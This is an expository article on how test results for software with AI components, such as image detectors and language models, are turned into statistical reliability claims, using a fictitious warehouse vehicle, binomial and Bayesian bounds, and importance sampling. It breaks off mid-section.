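# From test results to measures of trust: quantifying the reliability of software with AI-based components

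## What does it mean to turn test results into a measure of trust?

Software reliability engineering studies how often programs fail in use, and how to establish this before relying on them. Its standard examples are operating systems, flight controls and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. The field must now also deal with AI-based components, such as image classifiers and language models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Testing one of these components gives a count of the inputs it got right and wrong. The problem is whether these counts can justify a figure for how far people may rely on the whole product, and on what assumptions.

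### A learned part in an ordinary program

An AI-based component rarely works alone. Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, describe an AI-based system as software that contains AI components alongside traditional ones. A driverless vehicle that moves pallets around a warehouse can serve as an example, though the vehicle and its numbers are fictitious. A camera feeds images to a detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, which reports whether something is in the way. A radar backs up the camera, and hand-written code reads both signals and controls the brakes. Before release, the team runs the detector on 3,000 test scenes, each with an obstacle in it, and the detector misses 6. It misses 2 of the 2,700 daytime scenes and 4 of the 300 night scenes.

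The team can write a specification for the braking code. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, treat a specification as a set of permitted pairs of input and output; a program fails when it gives an output that is not permitted for its input. Nobody can write out that set for the detector. The team trained a network because no engineer knows how to express as rules which arrangements of pixels show a person crouching behind a pallet. As Felderer and Ramler point out, conventional development starts from rules, while a learning algorithm searches for rules in examples, and it is unclear at the outset whether it will find adequate ones. The requirements for the whole machine are often hard to pin down too. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for software that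 controls physical machines, they are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations.

This affects repair as well. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that engineers who find a wrong output cannot adjust the network's parameters to remove only that error, because they do not know where in the network it arose. They can retrain the network, but that may also change its behaviour on other inputs. So the team accepts from the start that the detector will sometimes be wrong. Felderer and Ramler observe that a component with 99% accuracy fails about once in a hundred runs, which conflicts with the practice of treating every deviation as a defect to fix. Software engineers also use "testing" to mean running a program to reveal defects, while machine-learning engineers use it to mean measuring a trained model's performance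 on data that they held back from training.

### The probability of failure on demand

A demand is one occasion on which the system or component has to do its job. A demand on the detector is one scene with an obstacle, while a demand on the vehicle might be a whole trip. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) allow a demand on a self-driving car to be a trip, a mission or a driving scenario, as long as the statistical assumptions hold at the chosen level.

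A failure is a demand on which the system does not deliver the required service, and the oracle is the procedure that decides whether this happened. In the warehouse, a person marks the obstacle in each test scene and a script compares the marks with the detector's output. This oracle can be wrong, because the person may overlook something and the script relies on thresholds that someone chose. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, therefore distinguishes the failure from the judgement about it. Once the vehicle is at work, nobody marks the scenes, and a usable oracle is much harder to find.

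The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use: how often it is dark, how often the floor is wet, how often the obstacle is a person. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the next demand drawn from this profile ends in failure. For a fixed, deterministic program and an accurate oracle, Zhao writes it as a sum over all possible demands, here in simpler notation:

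$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

P(x) is the probability of demand x under the profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, uses the term more narrowly, for dangerous failures of a safety function. Under this formula, reliability depends on how the program is used as well as on its code. The same detector can have different failure probabilities in two warehouses, and it can become less reliable without any change to its parameters if the owner adds a night shift. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call it a truism that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

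Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, give two reasons to describe software failures in terms of chance, even though a frozen program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time. Nobody can predict which inputs will come next, and nobody knows which of the untried ones would cause a failure. Anyone who did know would repair the program. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, say much the same from the management side, arguing that the statistics come from how the software is used because the software has no statistical properties of its own.

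Reliability, in the strict sense, is the probability of operating without failure for a stated number of demands or a stated time, under stated conditions. A probability of failure on demand covers only the next demand, so calculating reliability over a month from it requires further assumptions. This measure suits systems that act only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. For systems that act continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour instead. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2000 that some nuclear protection systems may fail on no more than one demand in ten thousand, while the usual interpretation of the rules for airliner flight controls allowed one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Comparing these two figures requires knowing how often the reactor needs its protection system to act.

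### Reliable, safe, secure

Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. It covers all the qualities that may justify relying on a system, including reliability, safety, security and fairness. NIST, the US standards institute, lists reliability as one of several characteristics of trustworthy AI. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues likewise treat reliability and safety as separate attributes, and add confidentiality when discussing security.

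A system can have one of these attributes and lack another. A warehouse vehicle that keeps braking for shadows is unreliable because it delivers pallets late, but it hurts nobody. A vehicle that follows its specification perfectly is reliable, but it is dangerous if the specification allows full speed past blind corners. A reliable system can also be insecure. A detector might miss almost nothing in ordinary traffic and still fail whenever an intruder sticks a certain printed pattern on a crate. The operational profile gives that pattern almost no weight, but an attacker does not choose inputs according to the profile. A vehicle whose software no intruder can tamper with may still be unreliable because it stalls every hour.

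Assessors can also use failure probabilities to evaluate safety. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, argue that the same statistical reasoning applies when the assessor counts only failures that matter for safety. Identifying those failures still requires a hazard analysis, which test counts cannot provide.

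Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system has that property in a stated environment. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. No system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, according to the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), so a useful claim has to be explicit about which properties and conditions it covers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require any reliability claim about AI to include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The claim "the detector is 99.8% accurate" lacks at least the first two.

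### Finding faults and estimating failures

In fault-finding testing, engineers choose inputs they have reason to suspect will cause failures, so that they can find and remove the causes. In acceptance testing, they sample inputs as they would occur in intended use, to estimate how often the software will fail. Frankl and colleagues call these debug testing and operational testing, and describe the operational tester as someone who waits for failures to surface on their own. Zhao compares fault-finding testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor has the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving exam. A test suite full of crouching figures in bad light may be excellent for improving the warehouse detector, but its failure rate would be a poor guide to how often the detector will fail in an ordinary week.

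A team also cannot treat a count of faults as a failure rate, partly because faults are hard to count. Programmers identify a fault by the change that removed it, and Frankl and colleagues note that another team debugging the same program might make different changes and so list different faults. In a neural network, a fault usually cannot be traced to a line of code. Failures are easier to count because they are events, which anyone with an oracle can record.

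Faults also differ enormously in how much trouble they cause. The classic evidence comes from a study that Ed Adams of IBM published in 1984, based on several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the data, with the faults grouped by how long a user would run the product, on average, before a given fault caused a failure. These are the averages over the nine products:

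| Average time before one such fault causes a failure (years of use) | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A team that removed every fault in the top two rows would have fixed 61.6% of the faults and prevented 2.9% of the failures. The bottom two rows hold 1.4% of the faults and more than half of the failures. The pattern hardly varied between products: the rarest class held between 31% and 35% of the faults in each. (Zhao and colleagues put the 5,000-year class at over 60%, but in the table that share belongs to the two rarest classes together.)

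In Zhao's example, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years cuts failures by 0.02 a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years cuts them by 0.2 a year, ten times as much. A program with many known faults can therefore be more reliable than one with few.

Adams studied hand-written programs of the 1970s and 1980s. His percentages may not hold for neural networks, but the arithmetic still applies. His rates are per installation, so a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years on a single machine causes about one a year across a fleet of 5,000. If that failure injures someone, the fault deserves attention however little it adds to the overall failure rate. Frankl and colleagues say that they weigh a fault only by its contribution to unreliability, not by its consequences.

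Researchers disagree about which way of testing improves software more. Cobb and Mills calculated from Adams's data that testing by expected usage is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as coverage testing, which tries to run every path through the program. Their calculation assumes that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. Frankl and colleagues modelled the question mathematically and found cases that favour each side. Hunting for serious failures works better if testers guess well where those failures lie, but otherwise it wastes effort on trivial ones. There is more agreement that, to estimate a failure rate, the tests must follow the operational profile, or the team must know how far its sampling departed from the profile and correct for it.

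### From six misses to a release decision

Getting from the detector's 6 misses to a justified statement about the vehicle takes a chain of inferences. The test outcomes are used to estimate the component's failure probability, which is then used to estimate the system's. The next steps are to work out how much confidence a claim deserves, decide on release, and make corrections based on data from operation.

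Four of the detector's six misses came from the night scenes, which make up only a tenth of the test set, so its failure probability in real use depends heavily on how much the vehicle operates at night. With so few misses, chance could also have made the count noticeably higher or lower. Statisticians allow for this chance variation with an upper confidence bound, a value computed so that the true failure probability lies below it in a stated share of repeated experiments.

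A miss by the camera does no harm if the vehicle's radar detects the obstacle. The radar helps less if the two sensors tend to miss the same obstacles. When a single cause makes both fail, the result is a common-cause failure, which testing the camera alone cannot reveal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past engineering disasters for AI, warns more generally that proving a component meets its specification does not show what happens when components interact. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong action follows, although no single component seems to have failed.

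Engineers also work backwards from a safety target for the whole system. Dong and colleagues break such a target down into requirements for each learned component, which the test evidence then has to meet. Few projects have numbers for every component. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, reports that safety cases in current industrial practice combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

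Zhao uses an invented customer-support service to show the difference between an estimate and the confidence it deserves. The owner will accept the service only if the upper confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and a bound of 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance, though it does not prove the service worse than 2.5% either. A full assurance case also includes design reviews, hazard analyses and other evidence, and researchers have proposed several ways to score confidence in the whole case.

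People decide whether to release the software, and the failure probability is one thing they consider. NIST says the decision should rest on an assessment in context that covers risks, costs and benefits and involves a broad range of interested parties. A miss rate that is tolerable in a vehicle moving at walking pace through aisles closed to staff may be intolerable in a fast vehicle among people.

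After release, the figure remains valid only while its conditions hold. Pan and colleagues want any change to the model, a tool or the workflow documented and the affected parts tested again, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply. For the vehicle, a retrained detector, a new camera or taller racking that casts different shadows could trigger retesting. Each working night also adds scenes to the 300 the team had before release, but these are useful as evidence only if somebody can tell afterwards which of them the detector got wrong.

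## How much can a count of passed and failed tests show?

The warehouse detector missed 6 obstacles in 3,000 scenes. To draw conclusions about future scenes from that count, the team needs a model of how failures arise. The usual model treats every test as a toss of the same biased coin. It assumes that the tests are independent draws from the operational profile, so the outcome of one scene does not change the probability of failure in the next. It also assumes that the version under test stays fixed, so every draw has the same failure probability p, and that the oracle is accurate, recording every failure and nothing else.

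### From a count to a bound

Under these assumptions, each failure contributes a factor p and each pass a factor 1 − p, so a particular sequence of n tests with k failures has probability p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). The failures can fall at different places in the sequence, and counting those arrangements gives the binomial distribution, the chance of exactly k failures:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

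The formula holds even if the detector performs unevenly, for example far worse at night, as long as the tests mix day and night in the same proportions as real use. Söhnlein and Saglietti, two software engineers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, list a roughly even failure probability across inputs among their preconditions. The binomial does not need this condition, but it helps keep an estimate valid if someone later applies it to a different pattern of use.

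The simplest case is a test campaign without any failures. A system with failure probability p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If this comes to less than some small α, then either the true failure probability is below p or the team has had a very lucky run. Solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs 46,050 runs without a failure, because ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 = −4.60517 / −0.000100005 ≈ 46,049.4. Söhnlein and Saglietti give 46,052, which results from replacing ln(1 − p) with −p. At 95% confidence, the same approximation gives an upper bound of about 3 divided by the number of failure-free tests. If the detector had passed all 3,000 scenes, the team could have claimed a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level.

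When k tests fail, the upper confidence bound is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α. With 6 misses in 3,000 tests, the estimated failure probability is 0.2% and the one-sided 95% bound is 0.39%, almost twice as high. For the night scenes alone, with 4 misses in 300, the estimate is 1.3% and the bound is 3.0%.

### The same count with a prior

The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many test campaigns. It is not a 95% probability that this detector misses fewer than 0.39% of obstacles. To get that probability, the team has to express what it believed about p before testing as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the results using Bayes' theorem.

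The Beta distribution makes the update easy. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), which has the same form as the binomial, so multiplying the two only changes the exponents:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$$

A team that considers all values of p equally likely starts from Beta(1, 1) and ends at Beta(7, 2995). The mean of that distribution is 0.23%, and 95% of it lies below 0.39%, the same figure as before. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½), lowers this 95% bound only to 0.37%, because the choice between such vague priors hardly matters with this much data.

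A strong prior can change the result a great deal. A Beta(1, 3001) prior has the same effect as 3,000 earlier tests without a failure, and it would halve the detector's bound to 0.20%. Anyone who uses this prior should be able to cite evidence as strong as those 3,000 tests would be.

### Failures too rare to wait for

For a detector that may miss one obstacle in a few hundred, a few thousand labelled scenes can provide much of the evidence needed. Testing is harder when the tolerable failure rate is so low that no feasible campaign would produce a failure. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much testing self-driving cars would need. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a rate, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet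 of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That distance is the minimum, and it is enough only if the car kills nobody during the test. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20% either way, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Frequent events are much easier to study. Drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so for injuries the zero-failure rule requires only about 4 million miles.

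Cars in service can reach mileages that test fleets cannot. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, according to *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, an article from the industry group NetChoice. This is four-fifths of RAND's minimum, but it does not answer RAND's question. The benchmark is an average over all American roads, and the taxis drive on only some of them. The miles also cover several versions of the software if Waymo changed it along the way. For other companies, it may be impossible even to calculate a crash rate, because American rules require them to report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the safety institute IIHS.

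Aviation's reliability targets are even harder to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

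Testing time depends on how often the system has to act. If one test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take the same 1.14 million years for a controller that handles ten inputs a second, but 1.32 years for a system that acts once a day and 16 days for one that acts once a month. They warn that systems that act less often usually take longer per test, and that somebody must check each answer. Still, testing is more practical for equipment that rarely acts, such as an emergency stop, provided that the team can simulate its demands quickly and faithfully.

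The team could instead extrapolate from its record of repairs, using a reliability growth model that fits a curve to the times between failures as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to data from six programs. For one of them, it predicted that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The team could not predict such a fault from the trend in earlier failures.

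Littlewood and Strigini also show that a program that has run for some period without failing has about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length, if the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate. The Beta model gives the same answer for demands. With a uniform prior and n clean tests, the chance of m further clean demands is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is close to one half when m equals n. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a billion hours must therefore watch the program run without failure for a billion hours. Someone who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

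None of this sets a fixed numerical limit, though people have often read it that way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that others had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and Littlewood and Strigini expect doubts about the oracle and the test equipment to become the tighter limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

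### How much testing prior evidence can save

One reply to RAND is that engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road, because they have simulated it, reviewed its design and verified parts of it. A Bayesian prior can take this evidence into account, but specifying one requires too much detail. An assessor may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the design goal is met", but a full Beta distribution also commits the assessor to a probability for every other value of p. When there are few or no failures, these extra commitments can determine the result.

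Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by using only what the assessor is willing to assert. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an early form for limited expert judgements. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended the method to tests with failures. Their assessor states with confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and also states that it cannot be lower than some floor, say 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is.

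Infinitely many priors agree with these two statements. The method looks among them for the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after testing. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior puts all its weight on two points. If the tests produced no failures, the favourable weight θ sits at ε, the worst value that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above the claimed bound p, where testing has the hardest time ruling it out. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence c after n clean miles:

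$$c = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}$$

Solving this for n gives the miles needed:

$$n = \frac{\ln\!\left[\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right]}{\ln\!\left[\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right]}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question, using a car whose makers aimed to make it 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that they succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of the classical 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. Honestly stating a weak prior belief can therefore require more testing than the classical calculation does. The two 95% figures mean different things, as with the detector, so the comparison is of how much testing a decision-maker would demand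 in practice.

The method also never supports a claim better than ε, however many miles the car drives, because the assessor has asserted nothing about values below that goal.

For a somewhat stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the formula requires about 186 million miles without a death, given 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues find that one death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The increase is so large because the worst prior now puts the favourable weight at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so a single death nearly eliminates that weight. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of floor. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the requirement is 2.2 billion miles.

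A prior is also conservative only for a particular question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, shows that the worst prior for a confidence bound is not the worst for the expected failure rate. An assessor who uses the confidence-bound prior to calculate the expected failure rate gets an optimistic result.

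### What the prior must rest on

The reduction from 275 to 69 million miles depends entirely on the 90%, so the source of that figure matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from history, as the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. Failure-free simulation could then raise the figure further.

Littlewood and Strigini had already examined arguments from a good track record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would give the required 90%. But a success here means a car known to cause at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, and establishing this for one car at 95% confidence takes 27.5 billion miles without a death. Eight such records do not exist. Nor does anyone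 have a good measure of how similar two software projects must be for the record of one to count as evidence about the other.

Zhao and colleagues place more hope in the car's architecture. A separate safety subsystem that does little more than stop the car can be simple and work without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. The warehouse vehicle's radar and hand-written braking code might serve as this subsystem. The prior then concerns the whole vehicle and relies on the subsystem catching the learned part's mistakes. This is more promising than a track record for the learned part alone, but Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars.

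The prospects are much better for modest reliability targets. Suppose the warehouse team wants to show that the vehicle fails to stop on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and is 90% confident beforehand that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Under the formula, the team needs 830 demands without a failure, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. A track record could justify the 90% confidence if each earlier vehicle model had about 30,000 recorded demands without a failure, which a busy fleet can collect. Prior evidence therefore helps most where testing alone was already nearly feasible, and much less with the extreme targets that led people to seek it.

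### When the assumptions fail

These calculations all rely on the three assumptions of the binomial model, and independence is easily violated. Suppose the 3,000 scenes came from 300 video clips, ten frames from each. A person crouching behind a pallet in one frame is probably still there in the next, so the six misses could be one obstacle that the detector missed six times. If outcomes within a clip of m frames have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten frames and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the 3,000 frames carry as much information as about 545 independent ones. The estimate stays at 0.2%, but the upper bound rises from 0.39% to roughly 0.9%.

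A long run without failures can also be misleading if the tests depend on each other. If 46,050 clean runs consist of batches of ten that always pass or fail together, they count as only 4,605 independent tests and support a bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The turns of a conversation with a language model also depend on each other.

Changing the version also means more driving, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much for their car. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version must still drive 19 million miles without a death before the same claim holds for it. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the strong prior applied to the old version and only a weaker statement links the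 two.

An inaccurate oracle distorts the count itself. Suppose it overlooks a share m of the real failures and raises a false alarm on a share f of the correct outputs. Real failures occur with probability p, and the oracle records 1 − m of them. Correct outputs occur with probability 1 − p, and the oracle wrongly records f of those. The apparent failure rate q is the sum:

$$q = p\,(1-m) + (1-p)\,f \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

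With a true failure rate of 0.2%, a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the apparent failure rate is 0.28%. False alarms distort the result more than misses do, because correct outputs are so much more common than failures. Even a perfect component would have an apparent failure rate of 0.1%, so the team could not demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with this oracle unless it knew the false-alarm rate precisely enough to correct for it. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct outputs, checked against a better judge, with no false alarms.

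Teams often deal with this by having someone recheck every recorded failure. This removes the false alarms but leaves the overlooked failures, since nobody rechecks the passes. The corrected bound is then the bound on q divided by 1 − m. For the detector, a miss rate of 10% raises the bound from 0.39% to 0.44%, and a miss rate of 50% doubles it.

In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero measured both kinds of error on a small network that reads handwritten digits. He hid the true labels and had two automatic oracles judge 20,000 tests, repeating this five times. The first oracle applied rules, some written by hand and some learned from data, and gave a reliability of about 92%, when the true value was 96%. The second took the majority answer of the network and two others as correct, which gave 98.6%. Expressed as failure rates, the rules gave 7.7% and the vote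 gave 1.4%, while the true rate was 4%. A vote cannot reveal an error that the networks share. Guerriero prefers the rules because they err on the pessimistic side, which is reasonable for safety, although a team that used them might reject a component that was good enough.

Reusing a test set also violates the statistical model, but in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the team trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true miss rate of 0.3%, and keeps the one that does best on the 3,000 scenes. On average, a version misses nine obstacles. If the versions' misses are independent, the winner will typically miss about four, so its measured miss rate is less than half its true rate. The chance that the 95% bound falls below the true rate is about 2% for a single version but about 35% for the winner. Real versions tend to miss many of the same scenes, which reduces this effect but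 does not remove it.

The team can allow for such a selection by dividing the permitted error among the versions. With 20 versions, the number of clean tests needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 rises from 2,995 to 5,989. No such correction exists when developers study the six missed scenes, retrain the detector until it handles them and report a perfect score on the same 3,000 scenes. Those scenes have become training material, so the team needs new ones.

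### Sampling where failures are likely

When tests follow real use, most of them cover cases that the component handles easily. Importance sampling tests difficult cases more often and then corrects for the shift. If inputs follow a distribution P in real use and Q in the tests, each failure is weighted by P/Q, the ratio of the input's probabilities under the two distributions. For example, if a tenth of the detector's scenes in use are at night but the team makes a third of its test scenes night scenes, a night miss counts as 0.3 of a miss and a daytime miss as 1.35. At the detector's observed rates, the expected result is still 0.2%, and the team reaches the same precision with about a third fewer tests.

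In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues used this idea to estimate very low failure rates of language models. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000. Ordinary sampling needs about 10 million tests to estimate such a rate with a standard error of one in a million. The researchers took nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics exercises, and varied the names and numbers to get roughly 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A model answered each problem several times, and the result counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

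The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio had a 1 for the cups of water, because the model kept converting units unnecessarily.

Kim and colleagues therefore let the sampling distribution learn where the failures are. It starts out uniform. In each of ten rounds they draw problems, pick out those on which the model failed, and make the names and numbers in them more likely in the next round. At the end they mix some of the original distribution back in, between 10% and 50%, so that no region drops out entirely and no single failure can get an enormous weight. The estimated failure rate is then an average over the N sampled problems:

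$$\text{estimate} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N}$$

Each s is the weight P/Q of that problem if the model failed on it, and 0 if it did not.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one problem with 16 votes. The next largest with the same settings was 17, and Gemini's saving fell to 2.75 with 8 votes and 1.06 with 4. With the most votes and the lightest mixing, 13 of 17 combinations of model and problem saved more than a factor of two, and one saved nothing. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors that a model makes every time, which are the ones the method can find. The savings would probably be much smaller for a product that gives each user a single answer.

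The estimates show differences that ordinary benchmark scores miss. On one problem with 16 votes, gpt-oss failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%, although both were more than 99.9% correct. But none of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues estimated by reweighting reached five nines. The lowest was 0.017%, or about one in 6,000. In several combinations the models never failed, so there were no failures to guide the search, and the researchers instead used an ordinary binomial bound of about 5 in a million. That bound treats a million draws from stored answers as if they were newly generated, but a wrong answer missing from the store could never be drawn.

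The search can also overlook a small cluster of failures. The final sample will then rarely include inputs from that cluster, and both the estimate and its confidence interval can be too low. The mixing reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The method also needs inputs that a template can describe, which is harder for photographs of a warehouse than for sums. Finally, the weights only adjust the estimate to match P, which in this study makes every combination of names and numbers equally likely, unlike the inputs of any real group of users.

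## How can tests be made to represent real use?

The warehouse detector's estimated miss rate of 0.2% is too low if the vehicle works at night much more than it did in the tests. The team can correct the estimate without new tests if it knows which test scenes were at night and how often the vehicle works at night.

### Weighting misses by condition

The detector missed 2 of the 2,700 daytime scenes, or 0.074%, and 4 of the 300 night scenes, or 1.33%. Suppose the vehicle meets 40% of its obstacles at night. Each rate then counts in proportion to the share of use it applies to:

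$$0.6 \times 0.074\% \;+\; 0.4 \times 1.33\% \;\approx\; 0.58\%$$

The same sum with the test set's shares, 90% and 10%, gives the original 0.2%, so the estimate has almost tripled. The estimate rises by about 0.13 percentage points for every ten percentage points of night work. If the team knows only that the night share is between 30% and 50%, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.45% to 0.70%, even before allowing for chance in the tests. Zhao finds a similar sensitivity to the assumed mix of tasks for a language model.

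The correction also makes the estimate less precise. The four night misses now make up 92% of the estimate, and the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, rises from 0.08 to 0.27 percentage points. For a cautious upper bound, the team can calculate a 97.5% bound for each condition, 0.27% by day and 3.4% at night, and weight the two in the same way. Both bounds hold together in at least 95% of repeated campaigns, so the team can claim a miss rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Testing more night scenes would improve precision most. A new campaign of 3,000 scenes would bring the standard error down to 0.11 points if 2,200 of them were at night, compared with 0.14 if 40% were.

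Reweighting works only if the night scenes in the test resemble the night scenes in use. If the team photographed all of its night scenes on dry floors and the real floors are often wet, 1.33% is the wrong rate, and changing the weight for "night" won't fix it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, divides demands into groups within which they are interchangeable in difficulty. *CUBICS* uses combinations of rain, wind and time of day. Engineers argue for a bound on the component's performance in each combination, then use the frequencies of the combinations to turn these bounds into an overall guarantee. But six conditions with three values each make 729 combinations, which would leave the warehouse team about four scenes for each.

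The weights also have to come from data, usually a log of past use. When the log is short, *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a range of prior beliefs about use instead of a single one. These priors all have the same total weight s but split it differently between conditions. If a log of M demands contains m from one condition, the estimated share of that condition then lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). With 50 logged obstacles, 20 of them at night, and s = 2, the night share lies between 38.5% and 42.3%, and the detector's miss rate between 0.56% and 0.61%. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior. Sampling error matters more, because with 50 obstacles the night share has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

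### Dividing the inputs into cells

Weighting by condition treats each test image as one draw and ignores how the classifier responds to slightly altered versions of it. Image classifiers can change their answer after tiny changes to the input. An adversarial example is an altered input that produces a wrong answer. A classifier is robust around an image if small changes leave its answer the same. Dong and colleagues developed a reliability assessment model for classifiers that combines evidence of robustness with the operational profile, and they believe it is the first to do so.

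Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input, written λ. It is the probability of failure on demand applied to a classifier, with an integral in place of the sum because they treat inputs as continuous:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\text{Op}(x)\,dx$$

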